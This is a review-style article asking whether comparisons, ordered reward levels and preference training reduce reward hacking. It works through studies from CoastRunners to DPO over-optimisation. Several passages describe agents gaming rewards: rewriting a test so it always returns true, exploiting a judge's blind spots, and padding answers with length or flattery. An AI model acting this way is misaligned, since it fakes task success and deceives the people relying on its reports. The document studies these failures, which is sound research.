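# Ranked, categorical and verbal feedback in place of numerical reward: does it reduce gaming?

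## Numerical reward, relative feedback and gaming

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Each action receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is normally a single number, called the scalar reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which today is almost always a neural network. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation the agent faces, the response as the action, and the policy as the probability of each response given the prompt.

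People rarely have a number for what they want, such as an honest answer or a program that works, so they train on a proxy reward, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is raising the proxy reward by means that do not achieve the intended goal. Because the agent games a number, one proposed remedy is to train on comparisons, ordered grades, categories or written comments instead. Versions of this proposal differ considerably in how much they still rely on numerical reward.

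### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The usual example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing. One remedy OpenAI suggested was to have people evaluate the agent's episodes. The post says a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling, but it reports no test of that.

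Language models game in ways that are harder to see in a replay. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cases by what the policy exploits: surface features that go with high scores, such as length or flattery; checkers that look only at final answers, so that fabricated reasoning passes; the blind spots of the model that does the judging; or the tests themselves, which the policy tampers with. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a simple example of tampering. A model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file, and a second file holds the test. The model can write to both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to always return "true".

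Theory gives a reason to doubt that any kind of feedback can eliminate gaming. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (rules that choose actions with some probability), two genuinely different reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones. A sensible test of any kind of feedback is therefore whether it reduces gaming among the policies that training is likely to reach.

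Checking whether a rising reward reflects real improvement requires a second measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a policy on a proxy reward and used a large model to supply a gold reward, which stood in for the true objective and was never optimised in training. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Over-optimisation refers to this later divergence between the two rewards, whereas gaming refers to the policy's behaviour. The divergence can appear before anyone has identified the behaviour causing it.

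### Cardinal, ordinal, categorical and verbal feedback

Feedback is cardinal when the size of a difference has meaning, as in "this summary is five times better than that one". It is ordinal when it gives only an order, as in "A is better than B" or "good, fair, poor". Categorical feedback puts an output in one of a few classes, such as pass or fail. Verbal feedback is a comment in ordinary language about what is good or bad in the output.

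Some feedback fits more than one of the definitions. A rater who gives 4 out of 5 does not necessarily mean that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, but a training procedure that averages ratings treats the steps as equal, which makes the ratings cardinal. Pass and fail are two classes that also form an order, but a rater can give a pass/fail verdict on a single output, while a comparison requires at least two.

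Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes many feedback formats. Raters may score one response from 1 to 5, give it a thumbs up or thumbs down, mark individual stretches of text as good or bad, or write a critique. They may also compare two responses on a graded scale, which records how much better one is than the other. One common version has five points and allows a tie. Anthropic's early Claude models used eight points and no tie, so raters had to prefer one response. Lambert says much of this detail is not used in training, because almost everyone reduces the data to one chosen and one rejected response per pair and stores the ratings separately. He adds that developers make little use of written critiques because they are harder to collect.

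### Three places where a number can enter

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them the games' own rewards. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and answered that one was better, that they were equally good, or that the two could not be compared. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign scores that predicted these answers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the policy to maximise the predicted scores. The three processes ran side by side, and each corresponds to a place where a number can enter:

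1. the judgement that people or machines give;
2. the model that researchers fit to those judgements;
3. the quantity that the policy optimises.

In this procedure people never gave a number, but the policy was still trained on one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists projects that do the reverse. They start with numerical ratings and deliberately turn them into pairs before fitting a reward model, so the model's training data leaves out the numbers people gave. "Learning from comparisons" describes both arrangements, though they have little in common. In every case below, it therefore matters which of the three places somebody changed, and whether a number returned at another.

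The step from comparisons back to scores usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

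The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can never determine more than these differences. The size of a difference does have meaning, so the formula turns ordinal feedback into cardinal scores. But that size reflects how reliably raters prefer one output, which may not match how much better the output is. Suppose 98 in 100 raters notice a corrected spelling mistake, and only 60 in 100 notice a corrected medical dose. The formula gives a difference of nearly 4 for the spelling and 0.4 for the dose. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

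A policy that trains on such scores may drift into odd outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Many procedures therefore subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. To compute it, one samples outputs from the trained policy, divides each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that began by choosing evenly between two answers and now always gives the same one has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. KL divergence does not distinguish changes that improve the policy from changes that make it worse.

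The quantity that the policy optimises can itself be relative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse and credit to Shao and colleagues, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each, and computes for each an advantage, which sets the direction and size of the policy's update:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

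Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same advantages, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change them. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the higher-scoring output gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores.

GRPO's feedback is relative, but in groups larger than two it still depends on the size of the score differences as well as their order. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the 10 gets an advantage of 1.70 and the 4 gets 1.34. This matters for gaming because a successful trick on a flawed scorer tends to produce an outlier. Pass/fail feedback also becomes graded, because the advantage of a passing output depends on how many others pass. It is 2.65 if one output in eight passes and 1 if four do.

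### Christiano's argument for comparisons

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, makes the case for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines having to rate a single action between 0 and 1 and finds this very hard, because his sense of how good the action is depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. For example, a clumsy paragraph that would be impressive from a weak model would be disappointing from a strong one. Saying which of two actions is better seems much easier.

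According to Christiano's essay, absolute scores would have to be sensitive to work, because training won't favour a slightly better output unless it gets a visibly higher score. They would also have to be consistent across a great many separate judgements, so that 0.62 today means what 0.62 meant last week. Christiano thinks these demands conflict, and any noise in the scores adds an error that a direct comparison would avoid. A rater with unlimited time could go through the possible actions and inspect the system to see what it can do, but no real rater can do this. Alternatively, a critic could propose a better action and the rater could lower the original's score accordingly, but this is already close to a comparison and is more complicated.

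Christiano expects the advantage of comparisons to be largest early in training, when all the outputs are poor. On an absolute scale they would all score near the bottom, but a rater can still pick the less bad of two. A judgment that "A is better" omits how much better, which Christiano accepts for most of the uses he intends. Comparisons can also run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no output is best. He handles this by treating the comparison as a game between two players.

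The 2017 experiments give this some support. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. They also found that a reward model trained to predict comparisons did much better on those robots than one trained to predict scores. In that second test, a computer generated both the comparisons and the scores from the task's true reward, so the result doesn't show what raters find easy. The researchers think comparisons probably did better because the rewards varied widely in scale and were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor scores worked consistently better.

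One objection is that a comparative judgement still depends on context, because the verdict may change with the alternative shown. A mediocre answer that beats a terrible one gets the same label as if it had beaten a good one. Lambert also stresses that preferences shift with framing and over time, and that the framing of a comparison can itself influence the rater.

### Ease of judgement and resistance to gaming

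Christiano's argument concerns the quality of the judgement. It is a separate claim that comparisons are also harder to game, and the 2017 paper contains a counterexample. In one variant, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the table-tennis video game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A computer made the comparisons using the true reward, so rater error did not cause the failure. The reward model was trained only on early play and captured part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Collecting fresh comparisons while the agent learned helped, but that remedy is not specific to comparisons.

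Lee and colleagues analyze which errors a comparison removes. They treat the true reward as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the response and one that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt-only part. When the reward model comes from a finite list of candidates, this removes an error term that appears in their guarantee for fitting raw scores. For linear reward models, neither fitting differences nor fitting raw scores is always better, because using differences can make the estimates noisier. The experiments they review also have mixed results.

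Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any reward error that depends only on the prompt, but a policy does not choose its prompts, so it could not have exploited that error anyway. It can exploit an error that differs between the two responses, such as a bonus for length or a confident tone, and comparison does not remove this kind. If raters prefer the longer of two answers regardless of content, their comparisons will contain the same bias. Relative feedback may still reduce gaming indirectly. A reward model fitted to cleaner judgements has fewer errors of every sort, and a policy that receives only the order of its outputs cannot benefit from one absurdly high score. Both effects are plausible, but experiments are needed to measure their size.

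### Three checks on a claimed reduction in gaming

Such an experiment first needs a measure of quality that training did not optimise, because proxy reward can rise through either gaming or honest improvement. In *Countdown-Code* this measure is exact because the arithmetic is easy to verify. A run counts as hacking when the test passes but the solution is wrong. Open-ended writing has no equally exact check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on one model's marks against a list of criteria, then has a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same responses, for evaluation only. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, and the paper treats their marks as a stronger reference than the training model's, but not as the truth. The panel can expose a policy that fools the training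 model, but it uses the same criteria, so a flaw in them would raise both sets of marks.

A fair comparison also requires that the methods face equal optimisation pressure. A method that learns slowly or is stopped early will show little gaming because it has optimised little. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to measure this pressure across different methods. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence for the same progress, so at equal divergence it would look safer only because it had made less progress. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. That comparison works only when both methods share a proxy, and a policy trained on rankings often shares none with a policy trained on ratings.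 In that case, it is fairer to compare how high the gold reward climbs under each method over the whole course of training, and how far it falls afterwards.

Finally, the result has to hold over several runs. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs, and Christiano and colleagues found training on learned rewards less stable than training on the true one. Their curves for computer-generated comparisons average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. The curves for real human feedback, the case of most interest, each come from a single run. On one robot, the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

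## Agents trained on ordered reward levels

Christiano and colleagues removed numbers from the human judgement but still gave the agent a numerical reward. A more direct approach is to have the environment return a level, such as "safe" or "dangerous", instead of a score. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) works out the mathematics. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent making a series of choices. It specifies the possible situations (states), the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. Weng replaces the numerical reward with a level from a finite list. The designer knows the order of the levels but not the spacing between them.

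### Weng's decision process

Weng uses a small example to show that inventing the spacing between reward levels is risky, because two scales with the same order can lead to opposite policies. In state 1, an agent can take a small reward and stay there, or take a big reward with a 50% chance of moving to state 2, where it earns nothing for one step and then returns. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, always taking the big reward is worth 3.2 and always taking the small one is worth 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, always taking the big reward is worth 16 and always taking the small one is worth 18.

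Without a numerical scale, however, the agent cannot add up its rewards over time, such as two "fair" rewards and one "good" one. Weng therefore counts how often each level occurs in a sequence, giving later occurrences less weight, and compares the lists of counts. One cautious rule ranks a list above another only if it has at least as many rewards at or above every level, but this leaves many pairs undecided. A lexicographic rule compares the counts of the best level first and moves to the next level only to break a tie. This decides every case, but it ranks a single top-level reward above a hundred rewards one level down.

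Weng next proves that ranking lists of rewards is equivalent to giving each level a number and comparing the totals if three conditions hold: the ranking is complete and consistent, adding the same rewards to two lists never changes their order, and any advantage can outweigh any disadvantage if repeated often enough. Ordered levels therefore avoid numerical reward only if at least one of these conditions is rejected.

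He proposes deriving the numbers from a reference point, such as an acceptable route for a robot or the policy already in use. When all levels are positive, each level is worth the number of rewards in the reference that it equals or beats. A standard algorithm can then maximise the total. The designer no longer has to invent the spacing between levels, but the choice of reference determines it.

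### Storing and comparing levels

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, do without a fixed reference and compare the available actions with one another. They start from Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps one number for each action in each state. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total future reward after taking that action. After each step the algorithm updates it:

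Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ makes later rewards count less, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The ordinal version replaces the Q-value with a list of counts, D, which has one entry per level:

D(s,a) ← D(s,a) + α [e + γ D(s′,a*) − D(s,a)]

The list e has a 1 at the level just received and 0 elsewhere, and a* is the action that currently ranks best in the new state. Suppose the levels are poor, fair and good, and an action's counts are 2, 3 and 5. The agent takes that action, receives "good", and reaches a state where the best action has counts of 1, 2 and 7. The paper's Q-learning experiments set γ to 0.9 and α to 0.1. With those values, the target is 0.9, 1.8 and 7.3, and the updated counts are 1.89, 2.88 and 5.23.

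To choose an action, the agent divides each list by its total, which turns the counts into probabilities. It then computes the chance that a level drawn from one action's list is better than a level drawn from another's, with a tie counting as half a win. If action A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for poor, fair and good, and action B has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, then:

P(A beats B) = 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.15) + 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.555

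With more than two actions, the agent averages each action's chances of beating each of the others and picks the action with the highest average. The agent is therefore still maximizing a number, but one that lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the order of the reward levels and how often they occur.

Dividing by the total makes an action that leads to two good rewards look the same as one that leads to ten, because both sequences are 100% good. Weng points out that proportions and counts give the same ranking only when the sequences have equal totals, and episodes that end early can violate this condition.

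A table of counts becomes impractical when there are too many states to visit. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network that predicts each action's Q-value from a description of the state. Zap and colleagues use a separate network for each action, with one output per reward level. They keep the usual stabilising techniques, such as retraining on stored past experience.

### What the experiments measured

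Zap and colleagues argue that ordinal rewards simplify the problem of reward hacking. An agent that receives no magnitudes can exploit only an incorrect order, and they expect an incorrect order to be easier to fix than incorrect numbers. Their experiments do not test this.

They used two small control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link arm. The researchers obtained the ordinal levels by ranking each task's numerical rewards. Their baselines were the standard algorithms trained on the original rewards, and the same algorithms trained on rewards rescaled by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100. The results average ten runs for Q-learning and five for deep Q-networks.

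| Task and algorithm | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Q-learning | 400 episodes: ordinal beats both baselines | 10,000 episodes: ordinal reaches the top score of 200 sooner |
| Acrobot, Q-learning | 400 episodes: original rewards do best; ordinal matches rescaled | 10,000 episodes: ordinal and original both win about 30%; rescaled wins less |
| CartPole, deep Q-network | 160 episodes: ordinal and original score near 150; rescaled stays below 100 | 1,000 episodes: all three do about equally well |
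| Acrobot, deep Q-network | 160 episodes: original beats ordinal | 1,000 episodes: ordinal and original win nearly always; rescaled wins about 60% |

Ordinal levels thus reduced performance only slightly on these tasks, although ordinal Q-learning took about twice as long to run on CartPole and one and a half times as long on Acrobot. The rescaled baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tests sensitivity to the offset and scale of rewards, not to a glitch that gives far too much reward. Subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so no reward became disproportionately large. The change can still matter, because subtracting a constant at every step alters the value of a longer episode, and smaller numbers can slow a neural network's learning.

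The researchers measured score, win rate, computing time and the margin between the best action and the others. The score and win rate came from the same task that supplied the rewards. The task had no loophole for an agent to find, and the researchers used no separate gold reward that could have revealed one.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) is more careful, although Fürnkranz is an author of both papers. It lists reward hacking first among four difficulties in designing rewards. When it introduces preferences as an alternative, it says they avoid arbitrary reward choices, reward shaping, reward engineering and predefined trade-offs between objectives, but it does not include reward hacking in that list. The later review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further than the survey by describing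 reward hacking and reward shaping and then saying that the field "promises a solution" to these problems.

### Wrong size and wrong order

Ordinal rewards give some protection against rare rewards that are much too large, because they discard magnitudes. Suppose policy A exploits a glitch that gives 100 points 10% of the time and scores 1 otherwise, while policy B always scores 5. A's mean is 10.9, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses A. An agent that considers only which policy scores higher more often chooses B, which wins 90% of direct comparisons and would still do so if the glitch gave a million points.

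This protection depends on the glitch being rare. If the agent finds a way to trigger it 60% of the time, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The rule also doesn't distinguish a glitch from a real breakthrough, so it would discard the same information if the 100 points reflected an excellent result that B could never achieve.

The same calculation applies to losses. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a draft on learning from comparisons, considers an action that gives a reward of 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. Its mean reward is −1.1, so an action that always gives 0 is better on average, but the risky action wins 90% of comparisons. Zap and colleagues motivate ordinal rewards partly with a medical example in which no number of cured patients should offset a death. Yet under their comparison rule, a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills 10% beats one that leaves everyone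 stable. They note that a designer can put death at the lowest level and write a policy that avoids this level completely, but this requires a rule beyond the comparison rule.

An incorrect order is a different problem, and removing the numbers does not fix it. If the proxy reward always gives a gamed output 8 and an honest one 6, replacing these scores with "better" and "worse" still puts the gamed output first. The CoastRunners boat outscored human players on average by circling, so ranking races by points would probably have favoured circling too. In *Countdown-Code*, a rewritten test passes, and "pass" ranks above "fail" however far apart the designer sets their rewards.

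Zap and colleagues could reply that these orders are easy to correct once someone notices the problem, which is plausible when each level has a clear meaning and a person can see which behaviour earned it. But reordering the levels cannot help when good and bad behaviour receive the same level. In an example from Wirth and colleagues, a robotic vacuum cleaner earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. A floor with hidden dirt then receives the same level as a clean one, and the designer needs a better sensor or a person to inspect the floor. Discarding magnitudes therefore protects against rewards of the wrong size only while the glitch is rare, and it does not protect against a wrong order.

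### Combining levels over time

The rule for combining levels also matters for gaming, because an ordinal reward alone doesn't determine whether exploiting a glitch is the better policy. If the three outcomes above are treated as levels, with 1 lowest and 100 highest, a lexicographic rule chooses policy A because only A ever reaches the top level. Weng's reference-point rule chooses B if the reference is the middle level, since B reaches it every time and A reaches it 10% of the time. It chooses A if the reference is the top level. In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng later proposed judging policies by a quantile, such as the median level. The median favours B, but the 95th percentile favours A.

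Comparing whole lists directly, without a reference, can also produce circular preferences, which Weng illustrates with five levels. Option X gives the second-best level 51% of the time and the worst level otherwise. Option Y always gives the middle level. Option Z gives the best level 49% of the time and the second-worst otherwise. X beats Y 51% of the time, Y beats Z 51% of the time, and Z beats X 74% of the time. Averaging over all alternatives, as Zap and colleagues do, resolves the circle in favour of Z. But the same agent would choose Y over Z if X were unavailable, so an action's rank can depend on which other actions are available.

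Wirth and colleagues find a related difficulty when people compare states only by their immediate merit. Such judgements don't show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one. They suggest that people can more easily compare trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions, but then the algorithm has to work out which actions to credit.

### Ordinal tree search

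Zap's agent uses the comparison rule from *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019). Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many continuations and averaging their results. In a platform game, it may stand still rather than jump a gap, because a few simulated deaths pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still. The ordinal version jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse.

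Joppen and Fürnkranz tested it on seven video games with four computing budgets each, and tuned every algorithm separately for each combination. Its average rank was 1.9, against 3.1 for the standard search. They judged success by wins and game score, so the results do not measure gaming. Computing the comparisons took 3 to 20 times as long as averaging. Noise adds to the computing time, because slightly different rewards all become separate levels. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz, 2019) limits this time by merging neighbouring levels into fewer buckets.

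### Comparing what happens next

Other recent work applies ordinal labels to reward models for language models, but Yu studies agents that act over many steps. Yu starts eight attempts from the same state. At chosen time steps, a judge compares each pair of attempts still running, based on everything that happened from that point on. An action's advantage is its average result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Because the judge compares everything that follows, reward levels never have to be added together. But in most of the experiments, a computer makes this comparison by adding up the environment's numerical rewards. The agent doesn't receive the magnitudes, but they still determine which attempt wins.

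On four control tasks, Yu found no significant difference between using these comparisons and using GRPO with numerical returns, but established equivalence on only one. PPO, a standard method that uses numerical rewards and a learned estimate of future reward, scored about three times as high on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

One variant did show gaming of a learned signal. Yu trained a model on the comparisons and used its predictions in place of the observed results when calculating the advantage. On HalfCheetah the agent learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse, while the model's accuracy on pairs of states stayed near 67%. Yu concludes that the policy exploited the model's errors about actions, which the accuracy figure did not measure. Over ten runs the final score averaged 798, compared with 1,481 when the observed comparisons set the advantage.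 Another variant also used a learned model but kept the observed comparisons as a correction, so the model could not override what the judge had observed, and performance did not deteriorate. This is more direct evidence about gaming than the CartPole and Acrobot results, although the agents in both conditions learned from comparisons.

Yu also trained agents to land a simulated lunar lander on the left half of its pad, using a hand-written reward that omitted the left-half requirement. These agents finished on the left in 52% of the episodes that did not end in a crash. Adding the requirement to the numerical reward raised this to 67%. Using a language model that was given the requirement in words and ranked descriptions of the attempts raised it to 99% over five runs. However, the agents trained with the language model landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 81% for agents trained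 on the original reward. In an earlier trial with the same language model, every episode ended in a crash. The descriptions had left out the lander's speed and whether its legs touched the ground, so the model could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

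## Over-optimisation of a score learned from comparisons

In the usual way of training language models on human preferences, people only rank outputs, and a model fitted to those rankings produces the numerical score that the policy trains on. The variant that deteriorated in Yu's experiments also put a fitted model between the judge and the policy.

### The pipeline for language models

The procedure goes back to Christiano and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues describe the version now standard for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on responses written by people, which gives the starting policy. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one pair from the public PRISM dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. The first model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". The second model's answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions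 can change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers remove its output layer and add one that produces a single score for a prompt and response. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

The Bradley-Terry formula supplies the probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, changes the policy to maximise

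average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to reach a high score.

The label in the South African example does not record the rater's reason. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious. A reward model that had learned to reward length or caution would predict this choice just as well as one that had learned to reward accuracy. If the policy started writing long, cautious, wrong answers, only the first model would score them highly. The reward model also gives a score to any response, including kinds that no rater has judged.

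### Error-free comparisons from a gold model

Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human ratings on that scale would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. This gold model scored pairs of responses, and the researchers recorded only which response scored higher. They made 100,000 comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

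These labels gave the proxy ordinal feedback without the faults of human raters, because the gold model's scores never changed and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the gap. A gap of 0.01 produced the same label as a gap of 3, so the labels also lacked the hint about size that disagreement between raters gives. The proxy still gave scores with gaps of every size, and the sizes depended on how the network generalised from the order.

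The researchers optimised the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy of 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response described a pothole as a weakness in a road that lets water in. Its proxy score was 0.95 and its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's, though few people would rate it the better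 answer. Gao and colleagues point out that single prompts are noisier than the averages, but the example also shows that the gold model's scores are correct only by definition.

### The two curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers found

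gold reward = d(a − bd)

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b how strongly the curve bends down. The values depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is down to 2.1 at d = 7 and back to zero at d = 10, after which the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from. In general the peak is at a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. These constants are only for easy arithmetic. The best of 60,000 responses reaches a d of about 3.2, so any decline in the best-of-n experiments came much sooner.

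Reinforcement learning gave a different curve:

gold reward = d(a − b log d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain now disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near the start of training.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

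Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise. A response that scores 4 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, score 2 points above the mean on the gold measure. The average gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it does not fall.

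Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than is useful. More careful raters would not have prevented this failure, because every label in the example is correct.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed roughly constant as the proxy grew and b fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

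Changing the policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A KL penalty, the usual precaution, did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

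Fresh comparisons, which helped the Pong agents, look more promising in theory. If developers divide training into k equal stages and fit a new proxy for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the gold reward at distance d increases by b × d × log k. In the example above, training to d = 7.4 with one proxy leaves no gain. Replacing the proxy halfway would give a gain of 2.6, almost twice the original peak. The prediction assumes that each new proxy has the same a and b and that the stages' distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

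### Training without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves that model out and trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods and found that quality still declines with further training. They also explain that a numerical reward remains implicit in the policy.

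The derivation starts from the objective above, average score minus β times KL divergence. Its best policy has an exact form: take each response's probability under the starting policy, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the score gives

score = β log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so subtracting their scores cancels it. DPO puts the remaining term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the raters' choices become probable. The score therefore comes from the policy itself instead of a separate network. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely.

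β controls how far the policy has to move. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. Their implicit rewards are then 0.07 and −0.07, which gives the preferred response only a 53% chance of winning under the formula. To reach 88%, the ratio between the two probabilities must grow during training by a factor of e^20, almost 500 million. With β at 0.5, a factor of 55 is enough.

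IPO and SLiC use the same implicit reward as DPO but different losses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens. SLiC's stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and IPO's is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises on either side.

### Declining quality under DPO

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each method and went through the data once. In place of the gold reward, they used each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries of 256 unseen posts to the summaries in the dataset.

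As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a small β did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. No comparison came up twice, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the starting policy and declined less than the other methods, with little or no decline for the largest model. The loss and the model size therefore affected the decline considerably, although every run used the same kind of ordinal label.

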